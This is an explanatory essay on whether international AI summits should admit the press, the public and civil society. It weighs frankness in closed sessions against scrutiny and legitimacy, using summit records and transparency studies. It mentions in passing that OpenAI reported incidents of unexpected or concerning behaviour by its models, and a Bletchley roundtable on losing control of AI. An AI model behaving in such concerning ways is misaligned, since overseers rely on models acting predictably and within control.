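# Should international AI summits be open to the press, the public and civil society?

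## The AI summits and the ways a meeting can be open

National governments have hosted a series of international summits on artificial intelligence since November 2023. Britain held the first at Bletchley Park, and South Korea, France and India hosted later ones. Heads of government, ministers and the chief executives of AI companies attend, along with varying numbers of academics and campaigners. At the end of each summit, governments sign a declaration that is not legally binding. *Do AI summits work?* (2026), an essay from the London foreign-policy institute Chatham House, calls a binding global treaty "a distant dream". The dispute over access is about who may enter these meetings, watch them, read about them afterwards or influence what they decide.

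The host almost entirely decides how open a summit is. Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a memo by thirty researchers and policy specialists, found that hosts had typically chosen the participants and set the agenda, and that the next host was chosen ad hoc. The series has no permanent secretariat, the office that organises meetings and keeps the records in other international processes. Climate diplomacy followed the usual order, in which governments signed a treaty that created a secretariat, which now organises the yearly climate conferences. With AI, the summits came first, and any institution will have to develop from them.

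Admission to one summit therefore gives a newspaper or charity no claim to attend the next, and a host that excludes it breaks no rule of the series. The United Nations' AI forum works differently. According to eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, non-governmental groups may take part once they are accredited and registered, individuals acting only for themselves may not, and anyone may watch on UN Web TV. These terms exclude some people, but everyone can read them in advance. Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) returned to the summit series eighteen months later in a paper with the same title, *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, and still found informal governance, host-driven agendas and an ad hoc secretariat. Switzerland will host next, and its officials told a workshop in May 2026 that they were considering how to institutionalise the series, according to Global Network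 Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* (2026).

### Four summits

| Summit | Host | Reported attendance | Who could enter which part | What came out of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom | About 150, by the host's count | Day one: invited governments, companies, academics and civil society. Day two: a smaller invited group | Bletchley Declaration (28 countries and the EU); a plan for state-led safety testing |
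| Seoul, 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea, with the United Kingdom | A list of organisations, without a head count | Leaders' session, online: a limited number of governments and companies. Ministers' session: governments with invited companies, academics and civil society | Seoul Declaration (10 countries and the EU); Ministerial Statement (27 countries and the EU); safety commitments from 16 companies |
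| Paris, 10–11 February 2025 | France, with India | Over 1,000 | Invited governments, companies, researchers and civil society; closed talks between governments and industry on day two | Paris statement (58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission) |
| New Delhi, week of 16 February 2026 | India | 600,000 recorded participants | Wider event: no invitation needed. High-level events: heads of state and chief executives, behind closed doors | New Delhi Declaration (86 countries and two international organisations, later 91 endorsers in all) |

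Switzerland will host the fifth summit at the Palexpo exhibition centre in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026).

Two attendance figures circulate for Bletchley because one is a plan and the other a count. Four weeks before the event, Matt Clifford, a leading figure in planning it, expected around 100 attendees, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'* (2023). The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) gives approximately 150 representatives, which is the better number because it was reported after the meeting. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) still gives 100, and is also the source of the figures for Paris and New Delhi. The ratio of about four thousand between the New Delhi and Bletchley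 figures doesn't measure how much more open New Delhi was, because the British figure counts delegates at a two-day conference and the Indian figure counts everybody recorded at a week-long event.

Each summit restricted access more tightly for sessions with more senior participants. The programme in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) scheduled mixed roundtables for the first day at Bletchley and, for the second, a meeting of the prime minister with "a small group of governments, companies and experts". At Seoul, according to the programme in the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), a limited number of participants joined the leaders' session, and industry, academia and civil society joined the ministers' session the next day. The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the technology industry, says that most of the first three summits were by invitation only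 and that hosts consistently reserved the second day for closed talks between governments and companies. Each of the three did have a restricted session, but at Seoul it was on the first day. New Delhi dropped the invitation requirement for the event as a whole but kept closed high-level sessions.

The agreements governments signed have changed a good deal from one summit to the next. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries and the European Union agreed that frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, could do serious and even catastrophic harm. They resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop domestic policies to address them. New Zealand joined the declaration a year later. On the summit's second day, a number of countries and the companies developing frontier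 AI agreed to state-led testing of new models before release.

Governments issued two texts at the Seoul summit. In the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), leaders of ten countries and the EU tied safety to innovation and inclusivity and backed cooperation between public AI safety institutes. Ministers of 27 countries and an EU representative then signed a longer statement that included a plan to identify thresholds beyond which a model's risks would count as severe. China took part in the summit, according to the participants list in the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), but signed neither text. Sixteen developers also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to test their models adversarially, protect the models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) and publish plans for severe risks, according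 to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025).

The Paris summit widened the agenda to include digital divides, jobs, energy and market concentration, and a group of founding members launched a platform for public-interest AI. Reports give either 58 or 60 signatories to the summit's statement. Both figures are correct, because the copy on the website of the Prime Minister of Canada lists 58 states plus the European Union and the African Union Commission. Neither the United Kingdom nor the United States is on the list.

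The United States and China both endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, a non-binding set of principles on inclusive and human-centred AI, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Business Today's *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026) put the initial number of endorsers at 88, made up of 86 countries and two international organisations. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined after the summit, bringing the total to the 91 given in Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*.

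Governments have also endorsed openness in several of these texts. At Bletchley they resolved to sustain "an inclusive global dialogue". At Seoul the leaders undertook to include a wide range of stakeholders in conversations about governing AI, and the Paris signatories credited their summit with an open and inclusive approach. Governments that signed these texts cannot easily object to openness in general, but they did not specify in these passages which kind of openness they meant, and there are at least four kinds.

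### Four kinds of openness

The plainest way to open a meeting is to let people into the room. This comes in degrees, because someone with a pass to the venue may be able to attend only side events and not the talks themselves. Every large summit has side events, which may be officially recognised but have no part in the summit's decisions. CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* describes one of them, an all-day AI Global Forum that the Korean foreign ministry ran at the same time as the ministers' meeting.

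A second kind of openness lets people watch or report on a meeting without taking part. A live broadcast lets people follow a session from anywhere, and a reporter can do much the same for readers.

A meeting's openness also depends on the record its organisers publish. After a closed session they can release a transcript, a summary or only the final declaration, so an outsider may have several pages to read that evening or a single paragraph of agreed language. At Bletchley, the UK government discussed the points of each roundtable with the chairs and published a summary the same day, in *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023).

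The fourth kind of openness is a say in the agenda or the text. Velasco and colleagues describe a range of involvement for countries that runs from attending and observing, through contributing to discussion, to negotiating and signing the final document. The same range applies to other groups, and consultation is near the bottom of it. Before Bletchley, the British government heard from outside groups at events hosted by bodies such as the Royal Society and the Alan Turing Institute. Its *AI Safety Summit summary of pre-summit engagement* says their views "helped shape the conversation". That may be true, but a contributor would find it hard to check. Participants in the workshop that the Global Network Initiative helped to run asked for a formal part in setting the agenda for Geneva and an account of how their contributions feed into decisions.

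A meeting can be open in one of the four ways without being open in the others. In an invented example, ministers meet for an afternoon to settle one paragraph on the testing of AI models, and a trade union wants access. The ministers might let the union's delegate sit in the room, on condition that she neither speaks nor repeats what she hears, and publish nothing, which gives the union presence only. They might exclude her but broadcast the session live, without keeping a recording. They might bar both her and the cameras, then release full minutes the next morning. Or they might do none of this but let the union rewrite a sentence of the draft a week beforehand. A union that cares about the paragraph would probably choose the last option, though it would look to a journalist like the most closed meeting of the four.

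### Who asks for access, and on what ground

The press, the public and civil society want access to summits for different reasons, and different things would satisfy them, though complaints about closed summits often group them together.

Journalists ask for access because they report to people who are absent. They need to observe, question participants and publish without the host's permission. They do not need a vote on the declaration, which a reporter who helped draft it would find awkward to cover. A few reporters who share their notes can serve many readers, so limited space is a weaker reason for excluding the press than for excluding everyone else.

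The public has a claim to access because it lives with the results of the summits and pays for them. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) puts the cost of the main event at around 6 million francs. The whole public cannot attend, so its claim is mostly to information: a broadcast, a usable record and perhaps a consultation before the event. The claim also extends across borders, because people in a country that was never invited may feel the effects of an agreement just as much as voters in the host country. Those voters can punish the host at an election, while people in the uninvited country cannot punish anyone.

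Civil society means organisations that belong to neither government nor business, such as rights groups, trade unions, consumer bodies and charities. They offer expertise that officials may lack, and many speak for particular people, such as workers whose jobs AI is changing. Both are reasons to let them speak at a summit as well as attend it. Unlike the press, however, they have to explain whom they represent and who gave them that task. Hosts add to the confusion by counting universities and think tanks as civil society, as the UK government did in *AI Safety Summit* (2023), its list of confirmed attendees. This groups representatives with people such as professors, who may know a great deal about AI but represent no one.

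### Legitimacy and transparency

All three claims depend on the idea of legitimacy. A decision is legitimate if those affected by it have reason to accept it. Velasco and colleagues use the word a little differently, to mean that a summit is broadly recognised as a fair, representative and authoritative place to make decisions. Their definition depends on what people actually recognise rather than what they have reason to accept. The two can differ, since a well-publicised summit could be widely approved of without having earned it, and a fair one could go unnoticed.

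Political scientists distinguish two sources of legitimacy. A decision has more input legitimacy when the people it affects, or others who can properly speak for them, helped make it. It has more output legitimacy when its results are good. If a dozen officials in a locked room agreed on a testing regime that prevented a disaster, their agreement would have little input legitimacy but a lot of output legitimacy. Much of the argument about closed summits is over whether a host can have both. Velasco and colleagues think that open participation scores high on legitimacy but can make concrete results harder to reach, while a select group works more efficiently but is seen as somewhat less legitimate. The two goals don't always conflict, because someone left out of the room may know why a proposal will fail. Output is also hard to judge soon after a summit, when the only visible result is a declaration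 that nobody has yet had to act on.

There are also two kinds of transparency. Process transparency lets outsiders see who said what while a decision was being made, as a broadcast of the negotiation would. Rationale transparency lets them learn afterwards what the participants decided and why, but not who said what. The British chair's summary of Bletchley comes close to rationale transparency. It includes a suggestion that governments might in some circumstances presume a model dangerous until its developer has proved it safe, and it records that multiple participants wanted existing voluntary commitments made legally binding in due course. It doesn't name those participants, so readers cannot tell whether the idea of binding rules came from a minister, a campaigner or the head of a company that the rules would bind.

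## Do closed sessions make governments and companies speak more frankly?

Defenders of closed meetings often argue that people speak more honestly when nobody outside can hear them. This is plausible, but no AI summit host appears to have given it as the reason for closing a session.

Matt Clifford, the British prime minister's representative for the Bletchley summit, explained the guest list on X in October 2023. He cited the small venue and the goal of a tightly focused summit, UKTN reported. He also said the summit was about frontier risk, so the companies attending should be "those building the most powerful models", according to the trade publication Tech Monitor. These are reasons to limit who attends and how many, but they don't explain why the host couldn't broadcast a session, since a camera takes up little space and doesn't change the agenda.

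Clifford gave MPs another reason a week after the summit, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). Part of the second day was for "like-minded" countries only, he said, because governments with a history of security cooperation were agreeing "quite intrusive safety testing" with companies in their own jurisdictions. He added that Chinese AI companies didn't serve customers outside China, and Western ones didn't serve customers inside it. This is again a reason for excluding a particular participant, in this case China.

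Clifford came closest to making the frankness argument when the committee's chair asked which points had been hardest to agree. He named open-source models, the breadth of the word "safety", and the place of countries that use AI but don't build it. He declined, "for obvious reasons", to describe the negotiations or what individuals had said in closed sessions. He evidently took confidentiality for granted and didn't explain why it was needed.

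### Bletchley's second day

The second day had two tracks. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak chaired a meeting of like-minded countries on security cooperation. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, chaired another for ministers from all 28 countries, who agreed to produce a joint report on the science of AI. China took part in Donelan's meeting and backed the report. Matt Clifford later described the plan in an interview with ChinaTalk as a "thin" global layer and a "thick" Western one.

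The public received conflicting accounts of China's part in this. The news site Rappler reported that China was not present on the second day. According to *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023), the Chinese vice minister Wu Zhaohui attended closed meetings that day, though nobody acknowledged this publicly at the time. Clifford's evidence explains both reports, because Wu was at the summit but not in the session on testing. A photograph dated 2 November, reproduced by ChinaTalk, shows Wu meeting Donelan there.

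Britain invited nine developers to the second day: seven that had already made voluntary safety commitments to the White House, plus the French company Mistral and Elon Musk's xAI. All nine accepted the agreement on testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten companies, because it counts Google and Google DeepMind separately, along with ten countries and the European Union.

The participants recognised the importance of working together to test the next generation of models for national security, safety and societal risks. Governments planned to build up their own testing capacity and to share results, when safe, with other countries where a model would be deployed. The statement is much vaguer about what the companies would do. Clifford told the MPs that it showed developers agreeing to provide access for testing before release, but the text contains no explicit promise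 of access. The UK government went further in its chair's summary, writing that companies had agreed to support "appropriate independent evaluation and testing" of their next models. An outsider cannot tell whether the companies promised more in the meeting than they would put in the joint text, or whether the UK government overstated what they had promised.

In any case, the agreement was not binding. Clifford said that the companies could in theory "renege and walk away from it tomorrow".

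It was also unclear how much of the agreement was new. Perrigo (2023), in *U.K.’s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress*, pointed out that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had already promised in June to give Britain early access to their models. Sunak did not explain how the new agreement differed, or whether governments would receive the models' weights or only be able to query them. Six days later Clifford told the committee that Britain had not asked for the weights because testers needed access in the form that the public would have. Sunak could probably have told reporters the same thing if it was safe for Clifford to tell Parliament.

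### What the frankness argument has to show

The case for closing a session to encourage frankness depends on four claims:

1. Participants say things in private that they would not say in public.
2. What they say makes AI safer or helps them to agree.
3. A narrower form of secrecy, such as withholding speakers' names, would not work as well.
4. The gain is worth more than the public scrutiny that is lost.

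Secrecy for security needs a different defence from secrecy for candour. Clifford told the committee that Britain's agreements with developers included "logging-free access", under which the government's test inputs would not be used in any future version of the model. A test question about building a biological weapon might help an attacker, even if the tester would be happy to ask it in public. Officials can cut such details from a record and publish the rest. Secrecy for candour protects speakers, so it would cover a minister's remark that contains no sensitive fact but would embarrass her at home. A host who closes a whole day on security grounds hides such remarks too, without having made a case for hiding them.

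The Bletchley summit offers little evidence that closed sessions made people speak more bluntly. According to the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, a "very polite but fundamental disagreement" ran through much of the discussion. Some of the more striking remarks came outside the closed sessions. Perrigo reported that Mustafa Suleyman, then head of Inflection AI, one of the nine developers, told a press conference that he didn't rule out pausing the training of new models within the next five years or so.

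Executives have since become more outspoken in public. Chan (2026), in *The king and AI*, reported that Anthropic's Dario Amodei had written that the industry might need to slow down. OpenAI's Sam Altman then posted that AI progress "could go very badly" and that slowing it was "well worth the cost". OpenAI also reported six incidents of unexpected or concerning behaviour by its own models that week. So executives don't need a closed session to express alarm about AI in general, or even to admit some of their own failures. The information they still withhold is probably more specific, such as a fault in a product they are about to sell.

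### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

The best evidence on how publicity affects frankness comes from the committee that sets interest rates at the US Federal Reserve. Staff had long taped its meetings to help them write minutes, but most members believed that no verbatim record survived. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, the chairman, Alan Greenspan, disclosed that transcripts existed. The committee then agreed to publish them after five years. Researchers can therefore compare what members said before and after they learned that their words would be published.

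In *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, Meade and Stasavage (2008) used transcripts of Federal Reserve policy meetings from 1989 to 1997 to record whether each member voiced disagreement with the interest rate Greenspan proposed. They studied speech because the formal votes were public throughout. Members became less willing to voice disagreement once they knew the transcripts would be published, as the frankness argument predicts.

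Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, found a more mixed result. They used a statistical model to sort the committee's language into 40 topics, then compared how newer and more experienced members changed after 1993. Newer members have less established reputations, so an audience should affect them more. In the policy debate, newer members interjected less and kept closer to Greenspan's language. In the discussion of the economy, however, they covered more topics and cited more figures, which suggests better preparation. Newer members also became more influential after the change, as measured by whether colleagues later took up the topics they had raised. Hansen and colleagues concluded that the gain in discipline probably outweighed the loss from conformity.

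Publicity made Federal Reserve officials more guarded, but it may also have made their meetings better. The example gives defenders of closed summits good evidence that people speak differently in private, but much weaker evidence that the difference is useful.

A summit also differs from a central bank committee, which usually meets eight times a year. Committee members share a legal mandate and can change their votes during a meeting if a colleague persuades them. Ministers and chief executives meet once or twice, represent institutions with conflicting interests and often arrive with positions their staff have already cleared. A minister reading out a cleared text will be about equally frank with or without a camera. But executives have sales and share prices to protect, so publicity might silence them more than it silenced central bankers. The record in the Federal Reserve studies also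 names the speakers and is published after five years. A live broadcast would presumably inhibit people more, and an unattributed summary less.

### Bargaining in public

Another reason for negotiators to want privacy is that an audience tempts them to posture. In *Open-Door or Closed-Door?*, Stasavage (2004) models this with game theory. A representative bargains on behalf of people who aren't sure whether she shares their interests. If they can watch, she can prove her loyalty by demanding more than they need. When negotiators on both sides do this, the talks may fail even though a deal would have suited everyone. In private she can compromise more easily, but her constituents can't tell whether she gave way for a good reason or because she secretly favoured the other side. The model shows how openness could do harm, but doesn't measure how often it does.

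The argument for closed sessions is strongest while governments are still negotiating a text, and at Bletchley they had largely finished before they arrived. Britain announced the declaration at the start of the first day. Clifford had already been to Beijing, and his team had been in contact with the White House weekly and then daily. Vidushi Marda, a delegate from the non-profit REAL ML, told Perrigo that most of the consequential decisions were "pretty opaque to us, even though we are in the room". If governments make their compromises in the weeks before a summit, the host could open much of the summit itself without exposing those negotiations.

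Small meetings may still be more productive, as Velasco and colleagues argued. The size of the Paris summit made consensus there much harder to reach, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. But this is a reason to limit the number of participants, and a meeting of ten governments can still be televised.

### Would a company admit a failed test?

Frankness would do most for safety if companies admitted when their own models were dangerous. In a hypothetical case, a developer is a month from releasing a model when it gives a tester workable instructions for making a nerve agent. The chief executive is attending a closed session like Sunak's, with ministers from eleven governments and the heads of eight rival companies. She thinks the ministers ought to know, because the fault may come from a training method the whole industry uses.

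If a company representative tells a closed session that her company's release may be late, rivals in the room can bring forward their own releases or call her customers. Closing the session keeps out the public and the press but not these rivals, who are best placed to exploit what she says. She would probably say nothing or speak only generally about challenges facing the industry.

She also has to consider leaks. Suppose fifty people, including aides, hear her, and each independently has a 2 per cent chance of repeating it outside. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 per cent. If she tells five officials at a government testing institute instead, the chance is about 10 per cent, and no rival is present. Clifford told the committee that Britain was already negotiating access agreements with three developers, and that commercial, intellectual property and security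 concerns made them hugely complex. Telling officials confidentially protects the admission better than a closed summit does, and it lets the host open the summit.

She might want her rivals there in one situation, if she suspects that their models share the fault. She may then propose that they all delay, which she can't arrange alone with a regulator. A closed session would let her test the idea without frightening her customers. That is a good reason for a short private session on a specific problem, but hardly for a whole day of them.

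### Two private meetings in 2026

On 17 June 2026, the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, had a working lunch with about a dozen technology executives in Évian-les-Bains, France. It was only the second time that G7 leaders had met private-sector representatives in a formal summit session (Kirton, 2026, *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance*). The lunch was closed, but part of the conversation was public by that evening. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, reported that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had called for a US-led coalition to shape international AI rules, based on what two people had told CNBC anonymously. The lunch produced no binding commitments.

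According to unnamed sources in a Quartz report (2026), Amodei also proposed coordinated limits on chip exports to China. He probably did not need a closed session to say this, since he had publicly argued for export controls in a January 2025 essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. The leaks are a poor sample of what participants said, because people may not have repeated the most sensitive remarks.

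The other leaders had a delicate subject to raise, because a week earlier the US government had barred non-Americans from using Anthropic's most advanced models and the company had suspended access for all customers, according to ABC News' *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026). A prime minister might complain to President Trump about this more bluntly over lunch than on camera, although Canada's Mark Carney had already said in a speech in Dublin that sovereignty requires "unhindered access to AI". According to the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto, President Macron said soon after the summit that he expected progress on access to leading American models, and reports emerged of a "trusted partner" programme. The lunch may have helped, but outsiders cannot separate the effect of its privacy from the effect of seating Trump and the executives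 together.

King Charles III's meeting at Dumfries House in Scotland on 17 September is an even less useful test. The King expected about 30 people at a private event where he would listen rather than give his views, according to Stan (2026) in *King Charles's AI guest list, and what it is not for*. The palace said the aim was to "advance thinking" on principles, Chan reported, so the guests had no agreement to negotiate. Journalists received the King's opening remarks, in which he asked for "sufficient means of control before it is all too late" (Associated Press, *King Charles meets artificial intelligence leaders as safety concerns swirl*, 2026). The executives' replies do not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot judge whether privacy made the executives franker.

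## Access for the press and the public

At Bletchley, reporters could get onto the site but not into the talks. The UK government put them in a media centre in a different building from the main event, UKTN reported. They got a handful of brief interviews and some off-the-record question-and-answer sessions. Officials warned them that security staff or the police might challenge anyone who left the media room without permission and a government escort. One prominent journalist compared the arrangements to those at an event run by the Chinese state.

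Some of the summit took place in front of the press. The chairs of the first day's roundtables reported back on a livestream that evening, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit: Day one review* (2023). Sunak gave a press conference at the end of the second day.

The UK government released the guest list the day before the summit opened. About two weeks earlier, campaigners from the non-profit The Citizens had asked the responsible department who was coming. Officials replied that it was "entirely normal" not to confirm attendees so far in advance, according to Byline Times' *Transparency Seems to Die a Death at the Government’s AI Summit*. Once the list was out, newspapers could report who was missing, but an excluded group had almost no time to argue for a place.

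### What the Bletchley summaries tell a reader

The UK government's summaries of the first day's eight roundtables each name the chair and list the main points. The roundtable on losing control of AI, chaired by the Singaporean minister Josephine Teo, considered "potentially even a pause" in some aspects of frontier development. Michelle Donelan's roundtable concluded that companies had to improve their safety policies in "months, not years", and that these policies could not replace regulation.

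Like the chair's summary of the whole summit, the roundtable summaries don't attribute points to speakers, so readers cannot learn who suggested a pause or whether any developer objected. Readers can only infer disagreements from hints in the wording. For example, the scientists' roundtable wanted to discuss open and closed release of models "but not too heatedly", which suggests that earlier discussion had been heated. The roundtable summaries cover only the first day. For the second, readers have only the host's overall summary and the short statements that participants agreed on.

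The Dutch digital minister, Alexandra van Huffelen, told reporters that companies had admitted they did not know exactly what their products were doing. She thought their presentations on their own safety policies were "a bit like school kids marking their own homework", and said that many people in the room, including government representatives, had found them inadequate. The UK government wrote in its summary of Donelan's roundtable that companies were "making significant progress" on these policies but needed to go further. Van Huffelen may have been describing a different roundtable, and both accounts may be fair. But someone who read only the summaries would not know how sceptical some governments were.

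### Getting in at Paris and New Delhi

Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026) report in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* that the Paris summit restricted access to its main event, but they do not describe how the summit treated reporters.

In New Delhi, disorganisation hindered reporters more than any policy of keeping them out. Guards turned away some registered journalists on the opening day, according to Voice&Data's *India AI Impact Summit Day 1*. The Express Tribune's *India's AI Summit opening in New Delhi marred by long queues, confusion* (2026) describes others who were unsure whether they needed a digital code or a physical pass, found that their passes weren't ready, or had nowhere to sit and write. The venue had banned laptops, and several journalists had to argue with security staff to bring theirs in, according to Fortune's *Inside India's AI Impact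 Summit* (2026). A government minister apologised for the first day. Still, reporters who got in could choose from hundreds of sessions, whereas the press at Bletchley could not enter any of the roundtables.

The New Delhi summit was also much easier for the public to enter. The exhibition opened to everyone on 17 February, and visitors could register by scanning a code at the entrance, according to Outlook Business' *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Kumar (2026), in *India AI Impact Summit*, reported 500 sessions, an exhibition with more than 500 start-ups, and just over 35,000 registrations on the opening day. Most of the 600,000 recorded participants presumably came after the exhibition opened to everyone.

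Access narrowed when the leaders arrived. Officials told delegates to leave the convention area by 4.30 one afternoon because Prime Minister Narendra Modi was hosting a dinner there for state guests and business leaders, though the exhibition would stay open to delegates until eight, according to NewsDrum's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Officials also announced restricted entry for the morning of 19 February, when Modi opened the main summit, Odisha Bytes' *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) reported. Civil society could not attend that day, according to Hickok and colleagues. Alondra Nelson, a former director of the White House science office, welcomed the end of the invitation rule but pointed out that civil society was missing from the main discussions when the technology executives were there. She was speaking on a panel in the last slot of the last day, held in what Alanoca and Okolo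 call "a far-off room".

Entry gave the public some benefits. Visitors could try products and listen to panels, and campaigners could hold officially accredited sessions. Hickok and colleagues' own side event drew more than 400 people. But they concluded that this participation did little to connect the public discussions with the summit's decisions, and they compared the summits to trade shows. Visitors to a trade show mostly learn what companies want to sell. People who had queued for hours to get in could find out no more about what ministers and executives said to each other than people following the news at home.

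### The scrutiny argument

Reporters might have found out more than the visitors did. The argument for admitting them runs as follows:

1. People should be able to check how public decisions that affect them are made.
2. They rely on reporters for this, and reporters can check only what they can see or read.
3. At a closed summit, reporters can't see the talks and can read only what the host releases.
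4. Closed summits therefore escape checking.

The first premise holds even if a summit produces only a non-binding declaration, which a host might argue is hardly a decision. Ministers attend summits as public officials and at public expense, and choosing to leave safety testing voluntary is a decision too.

The second premise is too strong. Reporters also rely on what people tell them, as van Huffelen's remarks show, and they can check results. A year after Bletchley, a journalist could ask whether the companies had given testers access to their models. It is much harder to discover afterwards who wanted a stronger agreement and who weakened it.

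The source of the information also matters. *Open Procedures and public legitimacy* (De Fine Licht and Naurin, 2010) distinguishes information that decision-makers release themselves from information that comes from a third party, such as a reporter or a whistleblower. Officials can edit the first kind before releasing it. The paper cites research finding that a free press reduces corruption more effectively than disclosure rules that officials carry out themselves. The finding is relevant to AI summits even if no one suspects corruption, because a host that writes the only account of a meeting can make it look better than it was. Closed summits largely escape independent checking while criticism could still change the result.

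One objection is that cameras encourage people to make speeches for the audience. In *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*, Fehrler and Hughes (2015) used a theoretical model and a laboratory experiment to study committees whose members care about their careers. They found that transparency made members worse at pooling what they knew.

But even a speech made for show can be useful later. After the Berlin Wall fell, older members of the European Union, including France, made grand statements about the unity of eastern and western Europe. About ten years later they had doubts about admitting the eastern countries, but they accepted them because refusing would have looked hypocritical. Similarly, if a chief executive promises on camera to let outsiders test her models, reporters can quote the promise back to her.

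Another objection is that the real bargaining will move elsewhere. When the EU introduced television cameras at meetings of its Council of Ministers, ministers started holding much longer private lunches beforehand, and the European commissioner Margot Wallström remarked that "we are gaining weight". The Council has also published its votes since 1995, and almost none have been against. De Fine Licht and Naurin suspect that this apparent agreement is partly a façade, with ministers settling their differences informally and then voting yes.

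This objection shows that a camera in the main hall would not make the whole summit public, especially as governments negotiate much of the text before they arrive. It is a weaker reason for keeping the camera out, because viewers would be worse off only if they mistook the broadcast for the real negotiation, or if moving the bargaining to lunch made the agreement worse.

### Do people accept a decision more readily if they can watch it being made?

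Hosts may hope that openness will make people more willing to accept a summit's results. De Fine Licht, Naurin and colleagues, in *When does transparency generate legitimacy?*, published in 2014, tested this idea in schools. Upper secondary students read about a conference at which the head and representatives of the students and teachers settled two rules: one on mobile phones in class and one on formal complaints against teachers. Each student read one of five versions, assigned at random, and rated how fair the procedure was:

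- The conference met behind closed doors and announced only its decisions.
- It met behind closed doors, and the representatives explained their reasons afterwards.
- The representatives gave reasons, and students could also watch the conference through a web camera.
- The camera version came with an extract in which the representatives argued respectfully and were willing to change their minds.
- The camera version came with an extract in which they bargained, made demands and used threats.

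Students rated the closed conference with no reasons given as less fair than every other version. They rated the version with a camera and a respectful extract as fairer than both closed versions and the version with a camera but no extract. Their ratings did not differ significantly between the closed version with reasons, the version with a camera alone and the version with a camera and bargaining.

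Explaining a decision afterwards (rationale transparency) did about as much for its acceptance as a broadcast of the meeting (process transparency) that people hadn't watched or that showed an argument. A broadcast did more only when the process was attractive to watch. International negotiators are more likely to bargain than to behave like the students' model representatives, so a summit host shouldn't expect a broadcast to win more acceptance than a good explanation would.

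Openness can even reduce trust. In a second experiment, described in the 2010 draft, members of the public read that health authorities would stop funding fertility treatment to spend more on psychiatric care for adolescents. Trust in the health service was highest among those who learned nothing about how the authorities had made the decision. In *Magic Wand or Pandoras Box?*, a thesis based on five experiments, De Fine Licht (2014) concluded that transparency can have a negative effect when decisions concern life and death. An open summit session on how much catastrophic risk to tolerate might provoke a similar reaction.

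A German experiment is closer to a summit because it concerned an international agreement. Juhl and Hilpert (2019), in *Wheeling and dealing behind closed doors*, asked 2,575 people to rate an imaginary deal between the EU and Australia, on either trade or the environment. Some people read that the negotiators had published every proposal online immediately, others read that the talks had been secret until they finished, and the rest read nothing about the process. The terms were identical. On average, secrecy made people about 16 percentage points less likely to rate the deal favourably.

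The effect of openness depended on the subject. Without any information about the process, 44 per cent approved of the trade deal and 76 per cent of the environmental one. Openness raised approval of the trade deal by 11 points but had no detectable effect on approval of the environmental deal. Secrecy lowered approval of the trade deal by about 9 points and of the environmental deal by about 20. If the public already likes the idea of testing AI models, a host may gain little approval from openness but lose a lot through visible secrecy. The school experiment suggests that a careful explanation after secret talks would recover some of the loss, but Juhl and Hilpert did not test this.

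All these studies measured people's opinions of a decision or the institutions behind it, not whether those opinions were justified. If a reporter reveals that ministers ignored a serious warning, public acceptance ought to fall. The experiments can help a host choose how to explain a decision, but they don't address the scrutiny argument.

### Five ways to report one session

Suppose ministers from ten countries and the heads of five AI companies meet for ninety minutes. One chief executive offers to delay each new model for thirty days of government testing if her rivals will do the same. A minister objects because the delay would hurt his country's industry. The agreed text mentions only "the importance of timely testing". The host could let outsiders know about the session in at least five ways.

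| Arrangement | What outsiders would learn | What it would cost |
|---|---|---|
| Live broadcast | The offer and the objection, with names, immediately | The executive might not make the offer, or might make it over lunch |
| Pool reporter, who attends and shares notes with other journalists | Much the same within hours, plus how people in the room reacted | Speakers would be nearly as guarded, and everyone would depend on one person's notes |
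| Reporters present under the Chatham House Rule, which lets them use what they hear but not identify speakers or other participants | That a company made the offer and a minister resisted it | Nobody could question either of them about it |
| Summary the next day | That participants discussed a delay, and perhaps why they didn't agree on one | The host would decide what to leave out |
| Full record after five years | Every word, with names | The information would come too late to affect the policy |

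A pool is the easiest of these to introduce, because summits already use pools for pictures. The photograph of Sunak's closing press conference in Perrigo's article came from one. News organisations would have to choose the reporters, because a host that picked them would again control the account of the summit.

The Chatham House Rule protects the executive less than it seems to. With only five companies in the room, a rival or a well-informed journalist might guess who made the offer, particularly if she had hinted at it before. The rule also protects the minister, whose voters have a good reason to know that he opposed the delay. But it would at least let independent witnesses report that someone made a serious offer and that the final text omitted it.

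A summary is safest for the speakers and can include the reasons that the students in the school experiment valued. But outsiders have nothing to compare it with unless a participant happens to be willing to talk, as van Huffelen was about Bletchley.

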